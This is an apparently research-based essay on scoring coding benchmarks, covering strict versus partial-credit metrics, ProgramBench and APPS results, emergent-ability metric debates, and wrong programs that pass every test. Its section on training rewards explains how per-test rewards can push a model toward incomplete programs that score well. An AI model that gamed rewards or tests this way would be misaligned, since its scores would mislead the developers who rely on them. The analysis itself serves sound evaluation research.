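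They also compared four models on tests written with and without these checks. On the stricter tests, pass rates were 20 to 30 percentage points lower, but the models ranked in the same order. A pass rate of 60% is therefore a poor measure of how much of a program works, because stricter tests could lower it to 35%. For this reason, the paper describes the share of tests passed as meaningful only for relative comparisons, a milder verdict than the website's "extremely misleading". The cleaning also weakens the complaint about simple tests, since no program can now get credit for tests that the dummy passes.

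Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues themselves rely on the share of tests passed. To compare the structure of the models' code with that of the originals, they needed rebuilt programs that worked similarly, so they selected those that passed at least 75% of the tests. That choice makes sense only if the share of tests passed is at least somewhat related to how much of the program works.

Test scores are the weakest evidence that a program works when its main function is hard to test. Cmatrix, another program in ProgramBench, fills the terminal with falling characters in the style of the film *The Matrix*. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) reports that three of four runs with a DeepSeek model passed 99% of its tests. The author suspected that the model had memorised the original code, or that the tests were trivial because a visual program is hard to test. If the tests barely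 check the animation, even a full pass would not show that the animation works.

Premise 3 is therefore right about absolute values but too strong about comparisons. It gives researchers a good reason to keep the share of tests passed out of their headline results, but not to stop publishing it. Yang and colleagues publish it and recommend it for diagnosing and improving models.

### Weighted tests

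The test case average counts a misplaced line of help text and a missed data error equally. An obvious remedy is to give important tests more weight. With weight $w_i$ for test $i$, and $s_i$ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score for a problem becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests a weight of 100 for a very important test and 1 for a little-used feature with poor documentation. Suppose 20 of the 770 tests in the zstd example have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. The program with the misplaced help text would score 99.96%, and the program that misses damaged files would score 96.4%. This ranks the programs correctly, but 96.4% is still a very high score for a program that can lose users' data.

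Weights alone cannot solve this, because enough other successes can always make up for a severe failure. The blockers in FrontierCode, which a patch must pass to earn anything, act as a veto. If $B$ is the set of blockers, the score is

$$\left(\prod_{i \in B} s_i\right) \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The program that misses damaged files now scores 0, and the other still scores 99.96%. Strict accuracy is the special case of this formula in which every test is a blocker.

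Deciding which tests are blockers is difficult. At ten seconds per test, one person would need about 690 hours, or 17 working weeks, to classify the 248,853 tests in ProgramBench, and a second person might well disagree with the results. People can take more care with smaller benchmarks. Mercor (2026) describes one in which agents build web applications, such as a copy of the scheduling service Calendly. Half of the score comes from 39 to 187 automatic checks per task. For the other half, an AI agent operates the finished application and marks each weighted criterion on a list as a pass or a fail.

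### Scoring in programming contests

Programming contests have long had to choose between strict scoring and partial credit. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly contest for school students, gives partial credit. A typical problem is worth 100 points, divided among several subtasks, each with its own group of tests. A program usually earns the points for a subtask only if it passes every test in that group. Subtasks often differ in input size, so a simple but slow method can earn the points for small inputs, while full marks require a fast one.

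Grouping tests prevents contestants from collecting points by luck. If a problem has yes-or-no answers, a program that always prints "no" might pass half of the tests, but it scores zero if every group contains at least one test whose answer is "yes".

It also removes much of the influence of simple tests. The flawed program for finding the second-largest value, from the earlier example, passed three tests on ordinary lists but failed on a list with a repeated maximum and on a list with only one item. Suppose these three kinds of input form groups worth 50, 30 and 20 points, and the designers then add ten more ordinary lists.

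| Program | Average, 5 tests | Average, 15 tests | Points by group | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 60% | 87% | 50 | 0 |
| Also handles repeated values | 80% | 93% | 80 | 0 |
| Also handles one-item lists | 100% | 100% | 100 | 1 |

The extra lists raise the first version's average but leave its points by group at 50. A group's points also have a clear meaning, because a program that earns them has fully handled one kind of input, which applies premise 1 to parts of a task.

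The same method could work for rebuilt programs, with one group for each command or feature. If every command in gotree had equal weight, the best rebuilt version would lose the points for one command out of more than 40 and score above 97%. A person or a model would have to sort ProgramBench's tests into these groups. Yang and colleagues tried using separate prompts to produce tests for six areas, including help output, configuration and subcommands, then settled on another method that produced far more tests. Grouping would stop simple help tests from inflating the score for everything else. Designers would still have to decide how many points each group deserves, but they would make a handful of decisions per program instead of hundreds.

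The International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main contest for university teams, gives no partial credit. A team solves a problem only if its program passes every hidden test, and the team that solves the most problems wins. The rule works because the organisers set around a dozen problems of widely varying difficulty, so even weak teams usually solve something. When teams solve the same number, the organisers rank them by time.

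The university rule is also more forgiving than it sounds. A team learns within minutes if the judges reject its program, and can then correct it and submit again. If the team eventually solves the problem, each rejected attempt adds 20 minutes to its total time. A ProgramBench agent submits once and never learns which hidden tests it failed, so it can fail the whole task over a small oversight that a university team could have corrected with a 20-minute penalty.

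## What partial credit shows that a strict score hides

Premise 4, that strict scores can now tell models apart, holds on some current benchmarks and fails on others. GPT-6 Astra fully solves 74.1% of the tasks in DeepSWE but fewer than 8% of the assignments in SWE-CoWork, a benchmark published in November 2026 that places agents in a simulated software company. Each assignment comes with 26 simulated colleagues who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*, reports that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 led the eleven models and passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests. Yet each finished at most eight of the 101 assignments. A model can therefore be "sufficiently capable" for one benchmark and not for another, so designers have to check this for each benchmark.

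### Scores at the floor

A test has a floor effect when most test-takers score at or near the lowest possible mark. It is then hard to tell from the marks who is better, or whether anyone has improved. ProgramBench had this problem at its release, when all nine models had a strict score of zero.

The share of tests passed still differed between models and between tasks. Yang and colleagues found that every model did better on small command-line tools such as nnn, fzf and gron than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter, and that the order of difficulty was broadly the same for all models. When they required each model to use a different programming language from the original program, the strict scores were all zero, but the share of tests passed fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 and improved by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models.

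A score of zero also leaves a model's ability uncertain. A model with a 1% chance of fully solving each task would still score zero on 200 independent tasks about 13% of the time. With a 1.5% chance, it would score zero about 5% of the time. Two models can therefore both score zero even if one is several times more likely to solve a task.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The floor can also distort how progress appears over time. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, credit this definition to Wei and colleagues, who catalogued 137 such abilities in 2022. On a graph, performance stays near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises sharply.

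Schaeffer and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2023. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument that the jumps come from researchers' choice of non-linear or all-or-nothing metrics, not from a fundamental change in the larger models.

To see how this could happen, suppose each answer is a ten-digit number, and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. A strict marker accepts an answer only if all ten digits are correct.

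| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Each row adds ten points to the share of correct digits. The share of correct answers rises by less than three points over the first two steps and by 65 points over the last one. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 60% of digits right would have a more than even chance of getting every answer wrong, so the strict score would probably not show its improvement from 50%. Probabilities multiply in the same way when a program must pass many tests.

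Du and colleagues replied with evidence that some thresholds do not depend on the metric. They trained more than 30 language models and compared each model's results on 12 datasets with its pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss dropped to about 2.2. These four were the examination set MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

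They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability the model gave to the correct option, also began to rise only near the threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It fell near the threshold too, but it had already been falling before that.

Du and colleagues point out that a falling Brier score does not always mean a better model. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead assigns 25% to each option, its score falls to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct one.

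This reply counts against the view that metrics create every threshold, but it applies less to long programs, because an MMLU answer is a single letter and has no sequence of parts whose probabilities multiply. Du and colleagues also found a gradual climb after the threshold rather than a sudden jump.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a run's random choices. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs succeeding and others failing badly.

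Zhao and colleagues accept that a hard threshold can create artificial jumps, so they repeated the analysis with a continuous error score and still found the two clusters. To compute the score, they took the model's largest error on any single token (a unit of text) in each sum, then averaged these errors over all sums.

They attribute the jumps to a gradual change in the odds of success. If 30% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, the typical run goes from failure to success while the average rises by much less. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a sudden jump, a smooth rise or even a fall, depending on the random seeds.

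Their test on a real language model gave a similar result. They replaced the top layer of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near 0% and others scored 25% or more. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. However, the runs near 0% had failed to learn the format for answering multiple-choice questions, so the split mostly reflected whether a run had learned that format and much less how much it knew.

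Both sides accept that an all-or-nothing metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Since 2023, the dispute has narrowed to how many jumps remain without such a metric. Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. They doubt that benchmark curves can settle the question and would instead look inside the model for a new mechanism that explains the ability. Most of the 137 catalogued abilities have not been tested this way.

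On a coding benchmark, a jump in the strict score alone is weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability. If the average share of test cases passed rises smoothly over the same models, the jump may be entirely due to multiplying the chances of passing each test. If both scores jump, the metric is a less likely cause.

### ProgramBench after its release

ProgramBench offers a small test of whether partial scores announce full passes in advance. Besides the strict scores of zero, the paper of May 2026 gave these results for its 200 tasks:

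| Model | Cost per task | Model calls per task | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.81 | 93 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $11.38 | 260 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $27.09 | 475 | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.80 | 124 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.51 | 94 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.33 | 89 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | $0.33 | 16 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | $0.04 | 18 | 0% |
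| GPT 5 mini | $0.03 | 15 | 0% |

Six of the nine models never reached the 95% threshold, so this measure also leaves most models tied at zero. The scores of the other three correspond to six, five and about three tasks, which is too few to rank them with any confidence.

The first full pass came within a week, from GPT-5.5, which was not in this table. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's designers, announced that the model had solved a task at its "high" and "xhigh" reasoning effort settings. One solution was in C and the other in Python, so this was probably not a single lucky run. He added that GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" was significantly better than Opus 4.7 at the same setting on every metric.

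The near-pass scores did not predict which company's model would succeed. Anthropic's models had all the near passes and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 had none, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later succeeded at high settings. SuanNi, in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, notes that it still fell short at lower settings. GPT 5.4 may have scored low partly because it did less work. Yang and colleagues ran every model at its vendor's default settings, and GPT 5.4 stopped after an average of 16 calls, against 260 for Opus 4.6. The near-pass scores therefore measured each model together with its settings.

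Near passes may be a better guide to which task will be solved next. SuanNi names the solved program as cmatrix, which a DeepSeek model also came close to passing in full. This is only one task, and its tests may be unusually easy. Testing whether the 95% mark predicts full passes would require full passes on many more programs.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a later offshoot, has 50 tasks of the same kind, with extra checks for duplicate and unfair tests. Its results page shows full passes, near passes and the mean reward side by side instead of only one score.

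### Rewards in training

Developers also choose between strict scoring and partial credit when they train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, can be 1 for a full pass and 0 for anything else, or it can depend on how many tests the attempt passed.

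When only a full pass gets a reward, most attempts at a hard problem get none. Many developers use GRPO, a method that compares a group of attempts at the same problem and favours those above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a full pass, about 8% of groups of eight would contain one, compared with about 57% if the chance is 10%. Rewarding each test passed can separate better attempts from worse ones even when none of them passes every test.

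Rewarding a model for each test passed can also teach it to settle for incomplete programs. Suppose 18 of a problem's 20 tests are ordinary cases and two are corner cases. A program that ignores the corner cases scores 0.9. If the model tries to handle every case, one time in six it makes a mistake that crashes the program on every test, so its average score is about 0.83. The per-test reward therefore favours the incomplete program. If only full passes are rewarded, the incomplete program scores 0 and the attempt at a complete one still averages about 0.83.

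Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. A program that passed every test earned 1.1, and one that passed none earned −0.1. Any other program earned a tenth of the share of tests it passed, so less than 0.1. In the example above, the incomplete program would earn 0.09 and the ambitious one an average of 0.90.

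They trained the model Qwen3-32B with this reward and with a full-pass reward, using three versions of the training tests. CodeContests+ is an existing collection of contest problems, and RobustTests is their improved set of tests for the same problems. The scores are the percentages of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of programming problems.

| Tests used in training | Full-pass reward | Reward with partial credit | Gain |
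|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 | 0.89 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 | 0.55 |
| RobustTests without its filter for invalid tests | 66.02 | 67.21 | 1.19 |

Partial credit helped in all three results, but each gain is smaller than the two to four points that a comparison on HumanEval needs even after averaging over repeated runs. If the reward made no difference, all three results would still favour partial credit one time in eight. Better tests raised the score by 2.43 points under the full-pass rule, more than partial credit did.

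The largest gain came where the training tests were worst. Zhang and colleagues inspected the tests that their filter had accepted and found that about 10% were invalid. Under a full-pass reward, one invalid test can leave a correct program with no reward, while partial credit still gives it some. Part of the benefit may therefore come from reducing the effect of invalid tests rather than from the earlier signal that partial credit gives on hard problems.

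The experiment had little chance of showing much of that earlier signal, because Zhang and colleagues kept only training problems that the model had solved in roughly 20% to 90% of its trial attempts. At a 20% success rate, 83% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one full pass, so the full-pass reward was not very sparse to begin with. Problems that the model almost never solves would be a stronger test.

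They also varied the maximum partial reward. Removing it clearly lowered the scores, but any value from 0.05 to 0.20 worked about equally well. This is probably because standard GRPO divides the differences within a group by their spread, so small differences count as much as large ones when no attempt in the group is a full pass. The cap of 0.1 therefore protects against half-finished programs only in groups where at least one attempt succeeds.

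Vetto tries to reduce the problem through its tests. Its designers want a task to leave room for partial progress without giving most of the credit for "reproducing a shallow interface". They have several AI models write tests independently, and then repeated tests are removed so that the same easy behaviour does not earn credit many times.

### When to drop the lenient score

Hendrycks and colleagues left "sufficiently capable" undefined. A workable definition is that the strict score separates the models people want to compare by more than chance would. Suppose model A alone solves $a$ problems, and model B alone solves $b$. As with GPT-Neo and GPT-2 on APPS, only these problems can separate the two. If the models were equally good, the difference between $a$ and $b$ would typically be about $\sqrt{a+b}$. The strict score separates the models if

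$$|a-b|-1 \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{a+b}$$

The factor of 2 corresponds to the usual limit of one false alarm in twenty, and subtracting 1 corrects for small numbers. If A solves every problem that B solves, A must solve at least six more to meet this limit. On a benchmark with 200 problems, that is a lead of 3 percentage points.

Many papers publish only totals. A reader can then use each model's total number of full passes as $a$ and $b$, which assumes that the models had no solved problem in common. This is the least favourable assumption, so any pair that meets the condition is separated whatever the overlap. Applied to all pairs of models in the APPS and ProgramBench papers, the test gives these results:

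| Results | Pairs of models | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory, full passes | 6 | 5 |
| APPS, interview, full passes | 6 | at least 3 |
| APPS, competition, full passes | 6 | 0 |
| ProgramBench, May 2026, full passes | 36 | 0 |
| ProgramBench, May 2026, at least 95% of tests | 36 | 6 |

By this standard, the strict score was already adequate for the introductory APPS problems in 2021, when the best model solved under 4% of them. The worry that it might hide improvement was justified for the competition problems. In ProgramBench, the near-pass score separated Opus 4.7 from the six models with no near passes, but it separated no other pair of models. GPT-5.5's first full pass did not separate it from any model, because one task is far short of the six needed.

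Strict scores well above zero can fail the test too. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard includes a benchmark of 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. Its top four entries fully solve between 28 and 32 checkpoints, or 14% to 16%. A lead of four is too small to separate any two of them, however many of the same checkpoints they solve. The leaderboard also gives a "core" score, which, judging by its name, covers only the main functions. On that score, the same four entries solve between 130 and 145 checkpoints. Opus 5.5 leads on the core score and GPT-6 Astra on the strict one. The gap of 15 between the highest and lowest core scores would be enough to separate those two entries if they solved mostly the same checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same problem are linked, which makes the result less certain.

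The test case average needs a similar check before anyone relies on it instead. The check uses one model's share of tests passed minus the other's, calculated for each problem. The average separates the models if the mean of these differences is at least twice its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of problems. Designers can drop the average from the headline once the strict score separates at least as many pairs of models. If neither score separates the models because nearly all of them score close to 100%, the benchmark needs harder problems. Partial credit will not help in that case, because the average is never below the strict score and has even less room left.

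Even after the switch, designers can publish the whole distribution of pass rates. Let $G(t)$ be the share of tasks on which a model passes at least a share $t$ of the tests. Yang and colleagues plot the same information as a curve for each model. Strict accuracy is the value at the end of the curve, $G(1)$, and ProgramBench's near-pass score is $G(0.95)$. The test case average is the area under the curve:

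$$T = \int_0^1 G(t)\,dt$$

The curve can distinguish models with the same results on both main scores. Suppose one model passes 60% of the tests on each of 100 tasks, and another passes 97% on 60 tasks and 4.5% on the other 40. Both have a strict score of zero and a test case average of 60%, but only the second has near passes, on 60% of the tasks. Its curve drops sharply between 95% and 100%, so its score depends heavily on where the designers set the threshold.

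When test suites differ greatly in size, a similar curve based on the number of failed tests would be more useful, because the same percentage allows far more failures in a large suite. A model that fails only one or two tests on many tasks could gain full passes quickly if those failures have simple causes.

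## Wrong programs that pass every test

According to premise 2 of the argument for strict scoring, a program that fails a valid test has not done the task. Strict accuracy counts finished programs only if the converse also holds, meaning that a program that passes every test has done the task. The converse can fail because a test suite checks only some of the possible inputs. A wrong program that passes every test is a *false acceptance*, or a "false positive" in many papers.

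### What a finite suite leaves open

Suppose a problem asks whether a given year is a leap year. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that years divisible by 100 count only if they are also divisible by 400. A model writes this program:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The suite tests 1996, 2000, 2019, 2024 and 2025, and the program gets all five right. But it returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year. The program passes the test for 2000 without containing the century rule, which that test appears to check.

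If a program must give a yes-or-no answer for each year from 1 to 10,000, five tests check five answers and leave 9,995 unchecked. Only one of the $2^{9995}$ possible combinations of those remaining answers is right. Testing still works fairly well because hardly any of the combinations match a program that someone would write. A program that passes five varied tests usually contains the right rule or something close to it, and the false acceptances come from programs that are only close.

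For tests drawn at random, statistics can put a limit on the remaining error. A program that fails on a share $q$ of all inputs passes $n$ independent random tests with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that $n$ passes still allow at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit is 13% for 21 tests, about the average in APPS, and 0.4% for 770 tests, the median in ProgramBench. The leap-year program fails on only 0.75% of years, so it would pass 21 random tests about 85% of the time. A tester would need 398 random years for a 95% chance of catching the error, but one who knows the calendar could catch it by testing only the year 1900.

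The formula assumes that tests are sampled at random, but designers usually pick them by hand. They look for inputs that are likely to break a program, so 21 well-chosen tests can rule out much more than the formula suggests. They can also overlook a case or write many tests that check nearly the same thing, and then the formula is too optimistic. Users' inputs may also differ from the test inputs. For example, someone who processes records from 1900 will often meet the leap-year fault.

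Random tests also miss some faults. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about a tree, a set of nodes that branch out from one root. The task is to add up the lengths of the paths from every node to the root, and a naive program walks each path separately. If a tree of 100,000 nodes is built by attaching each new node to a random earlier one, the average path has about 11 links and the program needs about a million steps. If the tree is a single chain, the program needs five billion steps and runs out of time. Random trees are almost never chains, so adding more of them would not expose the fault.

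Gaps in a test suite affect the strict score more than the average share of tests passed, because a strict score is a stronger claim about each program. If the leap-year program passes all 21 tests in a suite and a designer then adds a test for the year 1900, which it fails, its strict score drops from 1 to 0, while its share of tests passed drops only from 100% to 95%.

### Two rates from one check

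Hendrycks and colleagues looked for false acceptances in APPS among problems with only two or three test cases, where they seemed most likely. Some of these problems have just two possible answers, so a program can easily pass by luck. The researchers read every GPT-Neo program that had passed one of these small test suites.

| Tests per problem | Problems | Full passes | Wrong full passes | Share of wrong programs that passed | Share of full passes that were wrong |
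|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 890 | 12 | 8 | 8/886 = 0.9% | 8/12 = 67% |
| 3 | 765 | 6 | 1 | 1/760 = 0.1% | 1/6 = 17% |

The paper reported only the rates below 1% and concluded that its tests were less noisy than most human-labeled datasets. It calculated those rates by subtracting the correct programs from the total number of problems of each kind, which left 886 and 760 wrong programs, and dividing the false acceptances by those numbers. The rates measure how likely a wrong program is to pass the tests. Most of GPT-Neo's wrong programs were so far off that almost any test would reject them, which kept the rates low.

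Dividing by the number of full passes instead gives the probability that a passing program is wrong. Anyone who reads a strict score as the number of solved problems needs this rate. Half of the 18 full passes were wrong. GPT-Neo had 56 full passes on the whole test set. If the check covered the same run, at least nine of those (16%) were wrong, and its true strict accuracy was at most 0.94% instead of 1.12%.

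The two rates differ so much because GPT-Neo was rarely right. Let $c$ be the share of a model's programs that are correct and $f$ the share of its wrong programs that pass. If every correct program passes, the share of full passes that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-c)\,f}{c+(1-c)\,f}$$

On the two-test problems, $c$ was 0.45% and $f$ was 0.9%, so the formula gives 67% as the share of full passes that were false acceptances. For a model that solved half of these problems, with the same $f$, that share would be only 0.9%. The strict score is therefore least trustworthy when it is close to zero. The APPS paper raises the concern that low strict scores would hide progress, but such scores can also consist largely of false acceptances. If better models make subtler errors that tests catch less often, $f$ will rise and the share of false acceptances will fall less than the formula suggests.

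### The AlphaCode audit

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) made a broader check in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, while building a system for programming contests. They took 50 problems from each of four datasets, choosing only problems that a small version of their model had solved according to the tests, and read one passing program for each.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Attempts per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
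|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

Each row covers only 50 programs, so the rates are quite uncertain. The true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72% for the 60% measured on APPS, and from under 1% to about 14% for the 4% (two programs). The drop from 62% to 4% is still much too large to be due to chance.

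Li and colleagues made the CodeContests collection for AlphaCode. Its raw version had only the tests they could copy from the contest site Codeforces, which does not fully display tests longer than about 400 characters. To fill the gaps, they altered existing inputs, for example by raising or lowering a number or swapping letters in a word. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of computing per problem. They also dropped every problem from the evaluation sets without at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs, so that no program could pass by always printing the same word. The fall to 4% therefore results from both better tests and the removal of poorly tested problems.

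Even then, 46% of the passing programs were wrong or too slow. Only 4% were wrong, so the other 42% gave correct outputs but used methods too slow for the contest's limits. Small changes to a short input leave it short, so a slow method can still finish in time. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original tests for the CodeContests problems kept for training ran for 0.088 seconds on average, and that 99% finished within half a second. A program ten times slower than necessary could still finish most of them in about a second. Chambon and colleagues wrote 352,740 larger tests to expose differences in speed, along with 430,215 new tests of correctness.

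The number of attempts also affects these rates. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but one in 100,000 of its wrong programs happens to pass the tests. With 200 attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 0.2%. With 10,000 it is about 10%, and with a million it is almost certain. The problem then counts as solved, even though every program that passed is wrong. Heavy sampling adds such cases to the list of solved problems, particularly among the hardest ones. Li and colleagues note that they drew fewer samples for APPS and HumanEval, which tends to lower the rates there.

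The 60% for APPS is therefore more relevant to pass@k with a large k, and is not an estimate for a model that gets one attempt. An unknown part of Codex's higher APPS score with a thousand attempts per problem may come from false acceptances. The 95% limit from random tests is also unreliable with many attempts, because it holds for one program chosen in advance, not for whichever of many happens to pass.

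### Adding more tests

In 2023, Liu and colleagues applied the same remedy to older benchmarks with EvalPlus, which adds tests to HumanEval and to MBPP, another set of short Python problems. According to *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), EvalPlus alters existing inputs but keeps their data types, so that a list of numbers, for example, remains a list of numbers.

Altered inputs tend to resemble the originals, so they can miss faults that appear only on unusual inputs. To build HardTests, which covers 26,600 contest problems, He and colleagues instead had a language model write small programs that generate inputs. Some of these generators produce random inputs of realistic size, and others produce similar numbers of inputs for each possible answer. For a third kind, the model first comes up with several flawed solutions, then writes a generator for inputs that would break them.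 The expected outputs come from up to eight human-written solutions.

To measure the improvement, they collected programs that three language models wrote for 1,253 problems and used the contests' official tests or judging service to determine which were correct. They also collected human submissions to a separate set of 800 problems. The table gives the percentage of programs that were wrong among those that passed every test, for the easiest and the hardest problems. TACO is another collection of contest problems with tests.

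| Programs by | Easiest: TACO | CodeContests | HardTests | Hardest: TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 7% | 5% | 82% | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 7% | 10% | 7% | 66% | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 37% | 42% | 18% |
| Humans | 4% | 6% | 7% | 38% | 43% | 36% |

On the easiest problems, the older tests were already good enough. On the hardest, the same tests gave very different results for different models, as the formula predicts. The percentages for the smallest model are consistent with only 20 correct programs on the hardest problems. The CodeContests tests accepted all 20 along with 165 wrong ones, while HardTests accepted 19 along with 15 wrong ones. HardTests removed about nine tenths of the false acceptances, but the model had so few correct programs that 44% of those HardTests accepted were still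 wrong.

Nearly all of that improvement came from the generators. When He and colleagues used only the inputs that the language model wrote directly, 92% of this model's programs that passed every test on the hardest problems were wrong. Adding the random and balanced generators reduced this to 52%, and adding those aimed at imagined flaws reduced it to 44%.

HardTests improved scoring much less for human submissions. Averaged over all difficulty levels, passing every TACO test was a slightly more reliable sign that a human submission was correct than passing every HardTests test. He et al. plausibly attribute the difference to slow programs, which larger inputs are particularly good at catching. Programs that exceeded the time limit made up 30% of the wrong programs by language models but only 15% of those by people.

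In OJBench, Wang and colleagues use tests that the contest organisers released rather than generated ones. Each problem has an average of 32 tests, and a program must pass all of them. Strict scores fell as the suites grew, but the drop does not show how many wrong programs still pass every test.

### How many tests are enough

A large test suite can still be weak, as in APPS, which has 21 tests per problem. Luo and colleagues asked how many well-chosen tests a problem needs. They based their answer on the same table of failures that showed how much tests overlap. Each row is a wrong program, each column is a test, and a 1 marks a failure. The table's rank, usually below 20, is the number of linearly independent rows, which always equals the number of linearly independent columns.

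The rank is also an upper limit on the number of tests needed to catch every wrong program in the table. Suppose the rank is $R$ and a designer keeps $R$ independent columns. Every other column is then a weighted sum of these. A program with zeros in all $R$ columns would have zeros in every other column too, which means it would pass the whole suite. Since every program in the table fails somewhere, the $R$ tests must catch them all. Fewer may be enough. In an example like the one in their paper, four tests have these results:

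| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Test 3 is the sum of tests 1 and 2, so the rank is 3, and tests 1, 2 and 4 catch all three programs. Tests 3 and 4 are enough on their own.

This limit applies only to wrong programs that someone has already collected and run on a good suite. A new program can fail in a new way, and a designer who starts without a good suite does not know which 20 tests to write.

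Luo and colleagues built TC-Bench to measure how well automatic methods find tests that catch wrong programs. They first discarded programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, since almost any test would catch these. They then chose 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, under 2% of the submissions they started with, that fail in ways as different as possible. The best combination they tried, Claude Sonnet 4 with the HardTests method, caught 63% of them.

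That figure would have been far better on an unselected collection. When Luo and colleagues tried another method on a sample of 100 problems, it caught nearly all of the wrong programs among the full set of submissions, but little more than half of those in their selection. Common mistakes are easy to detect and make up most of any large collection. A test suite that rejects 99% of all wrong submissions may therefore miss many of the rarer kinds of error.

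*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added human-written tests to catch wrong programs that automatically generated tests had missed. The benchmark has 456 problems from major contests and more than 30,000 human solutions for checking the tests, including at least 20 wrong ones per problem. The generated tests rejected 89.9% of the wrong solutions. The team then recruited 67 experienced competitors to write tests that would catch the rest, and the final test suites reject every wrong solution in the collection and accept every correct one.

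The experts wrote their tests to defeat those particular programs, so the 100% is weak evidence that the tests would catch other wrong programs. A better estimate would come from wrong solutions that the experts never saw, preferably written by language models, since HardTests showed that models and people make different mistakes.

### Tests written against a particular program

The CodeHacker project automated the experts' part of this work. Its AI agent reads a program that wrongly passed a test suite, looks for a weakness, and writes code to generate an input that exposes it. An attempt succeeds only if the input obeys the problem's rules, the reference solution handles it, and the target program fails. Shi and colleagues found that the agent succeeded against 65% of its targets when it used DeepSeek V3.2, but only 24% when they turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

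They also checked existing test suites against human submissions for 2,000 problems. CodeContests, HardTests, TACO and CodeContests+ accepted between 14% and 25% of the submissions known to be wrong. Adding the agent's tests to CodeContests+ lowered the rate to about 4%. As with AetherCode, part of this drop is due to the design, because the agent had aimed its tests at wrong submissions from the same dataset.

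Measuring the effect on language models is a fairer test because the models wrote new programs. The last column shows the drop as a share of each model's original score.

| Model | Original score | With added tests | Full passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 61.9% | 59.7% | 3.6% |
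| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.9% |

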